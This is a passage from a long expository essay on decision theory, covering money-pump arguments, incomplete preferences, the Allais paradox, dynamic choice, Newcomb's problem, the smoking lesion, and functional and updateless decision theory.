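The money pump for cyclic preferences does not apply to other kinds of intransitivity, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. If the coffee drinker cared only about taste, she would be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but would still prefer three to one. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson constructs further pumps for such cases, but they assume completeness. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump.

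His conclusion is a normative claim, not a prediction that capable agents will lack cyclic preferences. He regards such preferences as irrational even in someone who will never meet an exploiter, because rationality should not depend on luck.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent can fail to prefer either of two things without being indifferent between them. Suppose she must choose between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album and has no preference. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has a *preferential gap*, which violates completeness.

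Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) builds on such gaps and disputes the claim that some theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated when another available strategy is better in one respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. Thornley reviews the results usually cited for the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies, and Dutch book arguments constrain only credences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects undominated policies with maximizing expected utility under some prior, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

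Thornley also argues that money pumps do not show that a rational agent's preferences must be complete. Suppose the agent has the egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the album and then to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. Neither trade goes against her preferences, so she could make both and lose a dollar, but her preferences do not require her to. Thornley suggests that she adopt a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she may keep the album but may not pay a dollar to get the egg back.

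If her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees the offers, this policy never makes her act against a preference. It could do so only by ruling out an option that is worse than something she gave up, and leaving her only with an option that is worse still. By transitivity, everything still available would then be worse than what she gave up, and she would have foreseen this and not given it up.

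Critics discussing Thornley's essay objected to its title. One noted that the cited theorems do concern a kind of coherence, called completeness reasonable, and asked Thornley for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system without it. A modest theorem of the kind he denies is also easy to prove. If an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and no series of swaps that ends where it began costs the agent money, then the agent's preferences contain no cycles. But an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences, so this theorem does not affect his main point.

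Gustafsson gives a stronger reply, rejecting the policy because it violates Decision-Tree Separability. By the time she holds the album, the egg is gone, and her having once turned it down should not affect her choice. If past choices cannot count, he can build a money pump that forces her to pay. She starts with the egg and gets four offers in order: pay $1 to end the trading, pay $2 to end it, swap the egg for the album, or swap the egg for the album less a dollar. Gustafsson assumes that she avoids any option that might lead to something worse than the alternative and cannot lead to anything better.

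At the fourth offer, she might choose either way. She would therefore accept the third, since refusing it risks leaving her with the album less $1. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and again might choose either. Refusing the first offer risks leaving her with the egg less $2 and cannot get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1, so she pays the dollar. Under Thornley's policy, she keeps the dollar. Having turned down the egg less $1, she would never take the egg less $2, so refusing the first offer carries no risk. The two philosophers agree about her preferences and the offers but disagree about whether a rational agent may take into account what she has already turned down.

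### Agents that behave like committees

Thornley's policy requires memory, because someone who gave up the egg for the album must refuse the egg minus a dollar, while someone who had the album all along may accept it. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth explains how such *internal state* affects whether preferences conflict. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences conflict if we consider only the cities. If we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states, the conflict disappears, but she can never trade one for the other, so she has no preference between them.

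Wentworth shows that any acyclic preferences over finitely many states match those of a committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to a change. If one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee will not trade either pizza for the other, and nobody can drain its money through a cycle of trades. Financial markets behave similarly, with the distribution of wealth among traders as the internal state. The result covers choices without uncertainty, and Wentworth conjectured that it extends to uncertain choices.

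Wentworth later changed his mind about whether committees of subagents are stable. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members have a reason to sign a contract that completes their joint preferences.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John. When one kind of offer is more common,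 the contract can use a lottery to decide who gives up a veto, so that they eat anchovy as often as before and pepperoni replaces mushroom.

The committee does badly here partly because it judges each offer in isolation. If it knew that a pepperoni offer would follow the anchovy offer, it could accept both, end up with pepperoni instead of mushroom, and keep its incomplete preferences. Wentworth replies that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley answers that an agent can assign probabilities to later offers and compare plans on that basis.

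A shortsighted agent cannot do this, but since she does not see what she is missing, she has no reason to change her preferences. Her designer might have a reason to change them, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or training could play the designer's role. Even then, completing her preferences helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose that half the time, an agent who takes the album can later swap it for the egg plus a dollar, and the other half, an agent who takes the egg can later swap it for the album plus a dollar. A shortsighted agent misses the extra dollar half the time, whether she always takes the egg, always takes the album or picks at random.

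Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, supports Thornley's position with a formal choice rule. An agent following the rule considers the plans that are acceptable to her now and picks any that was not dominated earlier by another of them. He proves that if she also reasons backwards from the end of the decision tree, she avoids dominated plans, even when chance events intervene, and that the rule never requires her to choose against her preferences.

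In the discussion of Petersen's result, a critic objected that the rule only makes the agent complete her preferences earlier, since she picks a plan at the start and then acts as if her preferences were complete. This matters to Thornley, who hopes that training AI systems to have preferential gaps will keep them willing to be shut down. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way and had no hidden preference. He seems right that the choice was open, but an observer who arrives after the mule has set off towards the hay cannot tell from its behaviour whether it prefers hay.

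### A plan that the agent would abandon

Independence raises the same issue about the past. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described a common pattern of choices that violates it. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But they also prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $5 million at 1, and let u be the utility of $1 million. The first preference requires 0.10 > 0.11u. The second requires u > 0.10 + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.10, so no value of u satisfies both.

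The conflict is easier to see in a decision tree. The agent has a 0.89 chance of getting nothing and a 0.11 chance of reaching a choice between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, planning to gamble gives her a 10% chance of $5 million, and planning to take the million gives her an 11% chance of $1 million. At the start she prefers the plan to gamble, but if she reaches the choice she prefers the sure million, because gambling would then carry a 1/11 chance of leaving her with nothing when she could have had $1 million.

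What she does depends on how she chooses over time. A *naive* chooser picks the best plan available at each moment without asking whether she will stick to it. She sets out to gamble but takes the million on arrival. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later choices and treats them as fixed. She knows that she would take the million, so she does not count gambling as a plan she can carry out. A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, so she gambles on arrival.

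The naive chooser is easy to exploit. Suppose she has a ticket that pays $1 million if she reaches the choice. She will pay $1 at the start to exchange it for one that pays out the gamble instead. If she reaches the choice, she will pay another $1 to change it back. Compared with keeping the original ticket, she loses $1 if she never reaches the choice and $2 if she does.

The sophisticated chooser foresees the second exchange and refuses the first. But she would pay $1 at the start for a contract that forces her to gamble on arrival, although she could gamble on arrival for free. Odysseus took the same approach when he had his crew tie him to the mast. The resolute chooser pays nothing in either case.

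### Statistical rules that researchers would abandon

Statisticians also choose plans in advance, and Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, examine rules that are optimal before the data arrive but that a researcher would want to drop afterwards. One popular standard, *minimax regret*, selects the rule whose greatest possible regret is smallest. A rule's regret in a state of the world is how much lower its expected payoff is than that of the best rule for someone who knew that state.

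Lim and Park take an example from the econometrician Jörg Stoye. A fair coin assigns each of 1,100 people to an old or a new treatment, which either succeeds or fails. The minimax-regret rule here amounts to counting points. Each success of the new treatment and each failure of the old one is a point for the new treatment, and every other result is a point against it. If the new treatment succeeds in 99 of 100 cases and the old one in 550 of 1,000, the new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 points for it and 1 + 550 = 551 against, so the rule chooses the old treatment. Yet the estimated success rates are 99% for the new treatment and 55% for the old, and the standard error of the difference is only about 2 percentage points.

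The rule can do this and still be optimal in advance because a fair coin would almost never produce so uneven a split, so a bad response to it barely lowers the rule's average performance. The example is therefore extreme, but Lim and Park also simulate samples of 1,000 and find a non-negligible probability that the rule keeps the old treatment when an ordinary significance test favours the new one, especially where success rates are close to 0 or 1.

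Lim and Park also ask what a researcher would have to believe to find the rule's choice reasonable after seeing the data. A minimax-regret rule maximizes expected payoff under a *least favourable prior*, the prior that makes the researcher's problem hardest. They prove that in this example every such prior gives probability 1 to a difference of about 2.3 percentage points between the treatments. No data can shift that belief, so the researcher would have to keep it even after observing a difference of 44 points.

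Their remedy is a sophisticated one. Before the study, the researcher assigns a probability to each possible data set and decides how she will judge actions once she has seen it, for example by their worst result within a confidence region. She then chooses the rule that does best on average by those judgements. Each data set adds a separate score to the average, so the best rule takes the best action after each one, as the walker with the umbrella did after each forecast.

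A researcher could be consistent in this way and still judge data poorly. When a minimax-regret rule is less cautious than a conventional significance test, Lim and Park blame the test, so they do not treat every conflict as a fault in the plan. A resolute researcher could also stick to the original rule, perhaps by binding herself to a published analysis plan, but after seeing 99 successes in 100 she would need a reason to stick to it.

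### Whether the past may count

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that a rational agent has no such conflicts. Hammond (2025) restates his principle of consequentialism in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*. The principle is that behaviour in any finite decision tree, including any part that remains after earlier moves, should depend only on which lotteries over consequences are still feasible.

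In the Allais tree, Hammond argues, an agent who reaches the choice between the million and the gamble faces exactly what she would face if offered that choice on its own, so she should choose the same way in both cases. If she would take the million, her behaviour in the whole tree gives her an 11% chance of $1 million. But a single choice at the start between that lottery and a 10% chance of $5 million offers the same feasible lotteries as the tree, so she should take the 11% chance there too, as independence requires. Hammond then adds a continuity axiom to derive expected utility maximization.

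His argument involves no exploiter, but it relies on something close to Decision-Tree Separability. He says dynamic consistency holds "by construction", because he treats each remaining part of a tree as a new tree and considers only what the agent actually does there. Earlier plans therefore cannot produce an inconsistency. Anyone who thinks earlier plans or risks matter will reject the construction.

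In 1989 the economist Mark Machina argued that an agent who violates independence cares about a lottery as a whole, so risks she has already run can still affect what she prefers. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. When the daughter wins the toss, the son asks for another, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. The mother can reasonably answer that he has already had his chance. Similarly, when Machina's agent reaches the choice in the Allais tree, she can gamble and prefer to do so, because she has already run an 89% risk of getting nothing.

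Hammond could reply that the mother cares about fairness, and that the description of the outcome should include the fair toss. This works well for the treat. But if we include every risk an agent has run in the descriptions of outcomes, independence no longer rules out any behaviour.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. A resolute agent can adopt a plan and treat having adopted it as a reason to follow through. She does better by her own initial standard than a sophisticated chooser, who has to buy a contract to get the same result. According to Petersen, AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of this idea under the name "updatelessness".

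The main objection is that resolute choice can require acting against present preference. Our agent has reached the choice, nobody is holding her to the plan, and she would rather have the million. She chose the plan for its 10% chance of $5 million, but those odds no longer apply because she now knows that she escaped the 89% chance of nothing. If she gambles anyway, she appears to be obeying an earlier self whose situation she no longer shares. If making the plan changed what she wants, then she does act on her present preference when she gambles. But her case is then close to Machina's, and she no longer has the preference for the sure million that caused the problem. McClennen's defenders can answer that an agent who can keep to her plans doesn't need contracts or masts to bind her. That is a good reason to want to be such an agent, but it is less clearly a reason to gamble once the million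 is within reach.

How an agent chooses over time also determines whether the other preferences in this section cost her anything.

| Preferences | Naive chooser | Sophisticated chooser | Resolute chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic (sugar) | may pay for the cup she started with | pays $1 at the first offer | never pays for the cup she started with |
| Incomplete (egg and album) | may end up with the egg less a dollar | pays $1 if past offers cannot count, and nothing under Thornley's policy | ends up with the egg or the album |
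| Allais | loses $1 or $2 | pays $1 to bind herself | pays nothing |

Exploitation arguments constrain an agent's preferences only when combined with a theory of how the agent chooses over time. If the agent considers only what lies ahead, these arguments make a strong case against cyclic preferences and a fairly strong case for completeness and independence. A designer who can build an agent that remembers its plans and keeps to them can prevent losses from exploitation without changing the agent's preferences.

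## Why decision theories disagree when choices are predicted

The umbrella example did not specify what it means to weight outcomes by their probability "given" the act. This matters once someone has predicted the choice, because the act can then be strong evidence about a prediction it cannot influence.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads "given" as ordinary conditional credence. An agent should choose the act that she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. If s ranges over the possible states of the world, the value of an act a is

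EU_EDT(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. When the agent cannot influence which state holds, she uses her plain credence in each state:

EU_CDT(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* gives a more general version, Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o), where o ranges over outcomes. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams. One sets the act to a, as if by an outside intervention, and works out its effects. Credences about the act's causes, and about anything else the act doesn't affect, stay the same.

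### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and a closed box. She may take only the closed box, or both. A predictor has already studied her and left. If the predictor expected her to take only the closed box, it contains $1,000,000. Otherwise it is empty. The predictor is right with probability r whichever choice the agent makes, and her utility is proportional to money.

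Under EDT, the two options are worth

- closed box only: r × 1,000,000
- both boxes: r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,001,000

Taking only the closed box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000r is greater than 1,001,000, which means the predictor's accuracy r must exceed 0.5005. A predictor slightly better than a coin flip is enough because the uncertain prize is a thousand times the certain one. At r = 0.99, the expected value is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both.

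Let q be the agent's credence that the closed box is full. Under CDT, taking that box alone is worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every q, and r does not affect the comparison. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the closed box from behind. Whatever the friend sees, he would want the agent to take both.

EDT uses the agent's credences given everything she knows, so the predictor's accuracy matters only if it applies to her in particular. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) discusses a predictor who asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If she is one, and knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can infer before choosing that the closed box is empty. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about what is in the box, so EDT also favours taking both.

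### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem is the usual counterexample to EDT, which might seem the better theory for getting rich if Newcomb's problem were the only test. In the imaginary world of this problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, value smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. In their version, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it.

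Suppose that 90% of smokers have the lesion and 10% of non-smokers do. An agent's chance of escaping cancer is then 10.8% conditional on smoking and 89.2% conditional on refraining. A simple application of EDT values smoking at $109,000 and refraining at $892,000, so she refrains, even though refraining does nothing to protect her. Under CDT, smoking is better by $1,000 whether or not she has the lesion, and almost everyone who has discussed the case agrees that she should smoke.

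Defenders of EDT usually answer with the *tickle defence*, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, the agent can notice the craving, or "tickle", before she decides. Suppose that noticing it raises her credence in the lesion to 0.9. The bad news has now arrived, and neither act adds to it:

P(lesion | smoke and craving) = P(lesion | refrain and craving) = 0.9

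Smoking is then worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so EDT agrees with CDT. The defence works only if the common cause acts through beliefs or desires that the agent can detect. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the resulting version of EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback for anyone who likes EDT because it favours taking one.

### When the agent already knows the prediction

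In a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once they arrive. He cannot enforce payment, but he can predict with 99% accuracy whether she will pay. Suppose dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

Once she reaches the city, paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened, so CDT tells her to keep the money. EDT gives the same advice, because she already knows she is safe and paying would be no further evidence of it. The driver usually predicts this and leaves behind 99% of agents who would refuse to pay. Their expected loss is $990,000, compared with $10,990 for agents who would pay.

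A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* notes that Newcomb's problem has the same structure when both boxes are transparent. In one version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box when it is full. An agent who sees the million can take $1,000,000 from that box or $1,001,000 from both. EDT and CDT both favour the larger sum, so agents who follow them seldom see the second box full. The prediction has to be conditional on what the agent sees, because an unconditional prediction would always be wrong about someone who takes only the second box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full.

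A follower of CDT takes both boxes whether or not she has seen inside. A follower of EDT takes one box while the lid is closed but both once she has seen inside. Suppose she can choose whether to look first, and the predictor foresees her final choice with 99% accuracy either way. Under EDT, not looking is worth $990,000 and looking is worth $11,000, so she would pay a great deal not to look. In the desert case, a follower of either theory would gladly sign a contract that forced her to pay the driver, much as the sophisticated chooser in the Allais tree pays to bind herself.

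### Why one-boxers end up richer

Defenders of one-boxing often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" If a hundred people take one box, a hundred take both, and the predictor is right about 99 in each group, then 99 one-boxers get the large prize and only one two-boxer does.

| Closed box | People who take one box | People who take both |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99 people get $1,000,000 each | 1 person gets $1,001,000 |
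| Empty | 1 person gets nothing | 99 people get $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers do far better on average, and everyone can see this in advance. According to the argument, CDT therefore requires agents to choose the option that foreseeably does worse.

Two-boxers answer that the averages compare people who had different opportunities. Most one-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers were choosing between nothing and $1,000. Each row of the table compares people who faced the same closed box, and in each row those who took both boxes have $1,000 more. Wells accepts this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, which separates success due to opportunities from success due to decisions. He then constructs a new problem in which, he argues, a similar argument succeeds against EDT.

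The reply leaves out why the opportunities differ. One-boxers face full boxes because the predictor expected them to take one box, so their good fortune depends on how they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue that the problem punishes two-boxing rather than rationality, and that anyone can avoid the punishment by predictably taking one box. A two-boxer can accept this as a reason to become a predictable one-boxer before the predictor arrives. But it doesn't show that giving up the $1,000 accomplishes anything after the prediction has been made.

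Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the wealth EDT's followers gain in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalize beyond that problem. The case for CDT is also disputed. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the principle that an agent should always choose an option that is better in every state she cannot influence. They still defend taking both boxes, but with an argument that connects rational choice with guidance and with maximizing actual value.

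### The effect of adopting a theory

Claims that one theory "does better" are hard to assess without a stated measure. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes measuring a theory by the average utility a population would have if a policy-maker got everyone in it to follow that theory, perhaps through education.

Sjölander's general results need two assumptions. Followers of each theory must have correct models of the quantities they compare, and a theory may affect their utility only through the acts they choose. Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and a third theory, *personal decision theory*, does at least as well as any other. Followers of personal decision theory each maximize what they themselves would get, whereas followers of Sjölander's version of CDT maximize the population average. If smoking benefits 60% of people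 and harms the rest, all followers of CDT smoke, while each follower of personal decision theory smokes only if it benefits her. Many defenders of CDT would say that an agent's credences should already reflect what she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have had the personal version in mind all along.

In Newcomb's problem, the assumption about acts can fail, because a person's theory may affect the prediction directly. Let Δ be the amount by which installing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Sjölander supposes that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box. Followers of CDT then gain $1,000 each from the clear box but lose an average of Δ × $1,000,000 from the closed one. CDT does better only if

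Δ < 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001

Personal decision theory also takes both boxes and scores the same as CDT, provided the predictor doesn't distinguish between theories that lead to the same act.

The predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. A predictor who reads people's theories from their neural activity or body language might have a Δ close to 1. Another might predict accurately from age, sex and education alone, because these influence which theory people hold. Changing someone's theory would not change that predictor's forecast, so Δ would be 0 and CDT would win.

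Sjölander's measure makes the disagreement more precise, but it is itself causal, since it evaluates a theory by what would happen if someone installed it. A defender of EDT could instead compare the people who already follow each theory, which brings back the argument about wealth.

### A Newcomb problem that someone could build

Neal argues that a predictor with enough money and few scruples could set up Newcomb's problem today using ordinary statistics, although philosophers have often dismissed it as science fiction. The predictor would group people by characteristics such as birthplace, height and brain volume, and measure how often each group takes one box. Because asking people what they would do is unreliable, she would convince a sample of them that they were facing a real Newcomb problem, with a predictor of some stated accuracy, and observe what they chose.

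In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts each category's more common choice, she correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To equalize these figures, she forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the larger category, and then correctly predicts about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. If this differs from the accuracy she told her sample, she repeats the exercise with a new sample until the stated and actual figures match.

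Some evidence suggests that such prediction is feasible. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist and the stakes were about a dollar, so the choices are weak evidence of how people choose after careful deliberation. But Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time. As Neal notes, this figure probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

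Participants also must not know both their category and how the predictor treats it. A participant who knows both can work out the chance that her box is full, so her choice adds no evidence. Neal shows that the predictor's overall accuracy still applies to a participant who doesn't know her category, or who has no information that distinguishes the categories.

Neal argues for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem by starting from the smoking lesion. In the original case, the lesion causes a craving, and nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. He then supposes that everyone has the same beliefs and wants to smoke equally, but the lesion makes people more likely to use a decision rule that recommends smoking. The agent's desire to smoke no longer tells her whether she has the lesion, so the tickle defence fails and evidential decision theory (EDT) tells her to refrain. Neal thinks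 she should still smoke, because her choice has no more effect on her health than before. He adds that if she could pay a little to learn whether she had the lesion, EDT would apparently have her pay, and then smoke whatever the result. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, discussing a similar test, replies that an act may be a symptom before the agent learns the result but not afterwards, so different acts can be rational at the two times.

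Neal's next case is an *impersonal* Newcomb problem. The predictor makes one forecast for a whole city and fills every closed box if most residents would take one box. You know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. If you see yourself as a typical resident, choosing one box raises your credence that the boxes are full from 0.5 to 0.8. EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. Yet every resident's closed box has the same contents, so those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. This case differs little from one in which the predictor makes a separate forecast for each category of people, and Neal concludes that you should take both boxes there too.

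A committed defender of EDT can reject Neal's argument at the altered lesion, where he relies on an intuition that he admits an opponent might not share. The impersonal case is a better argument against people who take one box because one-boxers are rich, since within any city one-boxers are no richer than two-boxers. But the argument about wealth applies again if we compare residents across many cities. If half the cities have 80% one-boxers and half have 20%, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. The result of Sjölander's measure depends on when the policy-maker acts. Converting a city to CDT after the predictor's survey gains each one-boxer $1,000, but converting it before the survey would cost everyone the million if the city would otherwise have a one-boxing majority.

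Neal, by contrast, argues that CDT also recommends taking one box if the predictor is almost never wrong. He reasons that such accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was not the real participant. If you think you are equally likely to be the participant or the simulation, and you care about the money in both cases, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box and a 50% chance of costing you $1,000. Neal accepts that some people will think this is no longer Newcomb's problem.

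### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. They think the two cases differ because a predictor models how the agent decides and a lesion does not. A follower of CDT already treats them differently if she can make binding commitments in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the prediction, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would have no reason to commit to not smoking, since that would not remove the lesion.

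In their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function, which takes her beliefs, goals and situation and returns an act. For each possible output, she asks what the world would be like if this function returned it, and she chooses the output with the best results. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

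EU_FDT(a) = Σ P(s † a) × U(a, s)

where P(s † a) is the probability that state s would hold if the agent's algorithm returned a.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but both display 7336 if they work properly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defines subjunctive dependence similarly, in terms of several implementations of one function.

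In a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason identically in separate rooms, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) defects because her choice cannot affect her twin's. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) cooperates because she reasons that her twin's decision function will return the same output as hers. In Newcomb's problem, the follower of FDT supposes that the predictor's model of her would return the same answer as she does, so she takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion does not compute anything about her decision, so she holds its probability fixed and smokes.

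| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who models the agent | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion, without a noticeable craving | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| Transparent Newcomb, with the million in view | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, after reaching the city | refuse to pay | refuse to pay | pay |

The FDT agent pays when she reaches the city because the driver's decision in the desert depended on what her decision function outputs once she is safe. Like the resolute chooser in the Allais tree, she doesn't need a contract to bind her.

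### Which function an agent computes

FDT depends on facts about which systems compute the agent's function, and MacAskill doubts that such facts exist. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the calculator computes the negative of each sum. If its meaning is reversed, the calculator computes the same sums as ours. The physical process is the same in either case, so MacAskill concludes that the function depends on how we interpret the symbols. Whether a predictor ran your algorithm would then also depend on interpretation, and so would the number of boxes you should take under FDT.

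The calculators alone do not prove this much. Under either interpretation, if 6288 and 1048 had a different sum, the foreign display would change along with ours. FDT's recommendation depends on whether the predictor's forecast would change with the agent's output, and relabelling the forecast need not affect that. MacAskill anticipates the reply that different algorithms can depend on each other, and thinks it faces the same difficulty. His stronger argument for this is that, on most accounts of computation, a physical system computes a function if its states can be matched with the function's steps, and a complicated system allows a great many matchings. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. She would then have to suppose that the economy changed with her decision, although the economy is plainly irrelevant to how many boxes she should take.

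A defender of FDT must therefore say which matchings count. This task looks easiest when two machines run copies of the same program. Barnett thinks artificial agents are far more likely than people to face this situation. The task is much harder when the predictor is a human who forms a rough impression of someone's character.

FDT also requires an account of what would follow if something logically impossible were true. If the agent's function returns "one box", its returning "both boxes" is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 having a different sum. MacAskill says that to imagine arithmetic being different, he has to imagine different laws of nature and a world without atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to give such an account is an open problem. MacAskill considers FDT only the promise of a theory until they solve it.

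Even with a clear account of computation, FDT might recommend one box less often than its supporters expect. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She is not running anyone's algorithm, so FDT seems to treat the correlation like the lesion and recommend both boxes. The same would apply to Neal's predictor, who also uses categories. FDT would therefore side with CDT in the one version of the problem that someone could build now. The AI researcher Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that supporters could accept this. MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He also thinks there is no sharp line between a physical cause and a predictor, so if we gradually made a lesion more like an agent, a tiny physical change would at some point switch FDT's advice.

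In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also rejects the theory. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on it for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. According to *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, the debate is stuck on intuitions about what the theory recommends, and the two sides may have different aims.

MacAskill's main example of a bad recommendation by FDT resembles transparent Newcomb. You are the last person alive and must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to take Right, and she left a note saying so. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the predictor's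 simulation of you would have returned it too and there would be no bomb.

Evaluated before the predictor acts, a plan to take Left saves you $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. It is the better plan unless burning to death is worse for you than losing $100 trillion trillion. But once you read the note, you know you are in the exceptional case, and following the plan will kill you.

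## How updateless decision theory chooses

In MacAskill's bomb example, a plan can look excellent before a prediction and fatal afterwards. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) goes by the earlier assessment. She ranks whole policies by her prior, and her later observations only determine which part of the best policy she carries out. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not yet use the name.

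### From a prior to an act

Dai asks his readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI assigns a probability to each of the many programs the universe might be, and a utility to each way a program might run. For every possible output, it works out how the programs would run if S returned that output on input X, then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

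In 2010 Dai revised the proposal so that the agent chooses a complete policy instead of a single output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out this version formally. It has five steps:

1. Fix a prior P over possible worlds. Worlds differ in matters that the agent's policy does not settle, such as how a coin lands.
2. List the policies, each of which assigns an act to every observation she might make.
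3. For each policy π, work out how good each world w would be if she had that policy, weight the result by P(w), and add up.
4. Take the policy with the highest total.
5. Find the present observation in that policy and perform the act assigned to it.

The quantity she maximizes is

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

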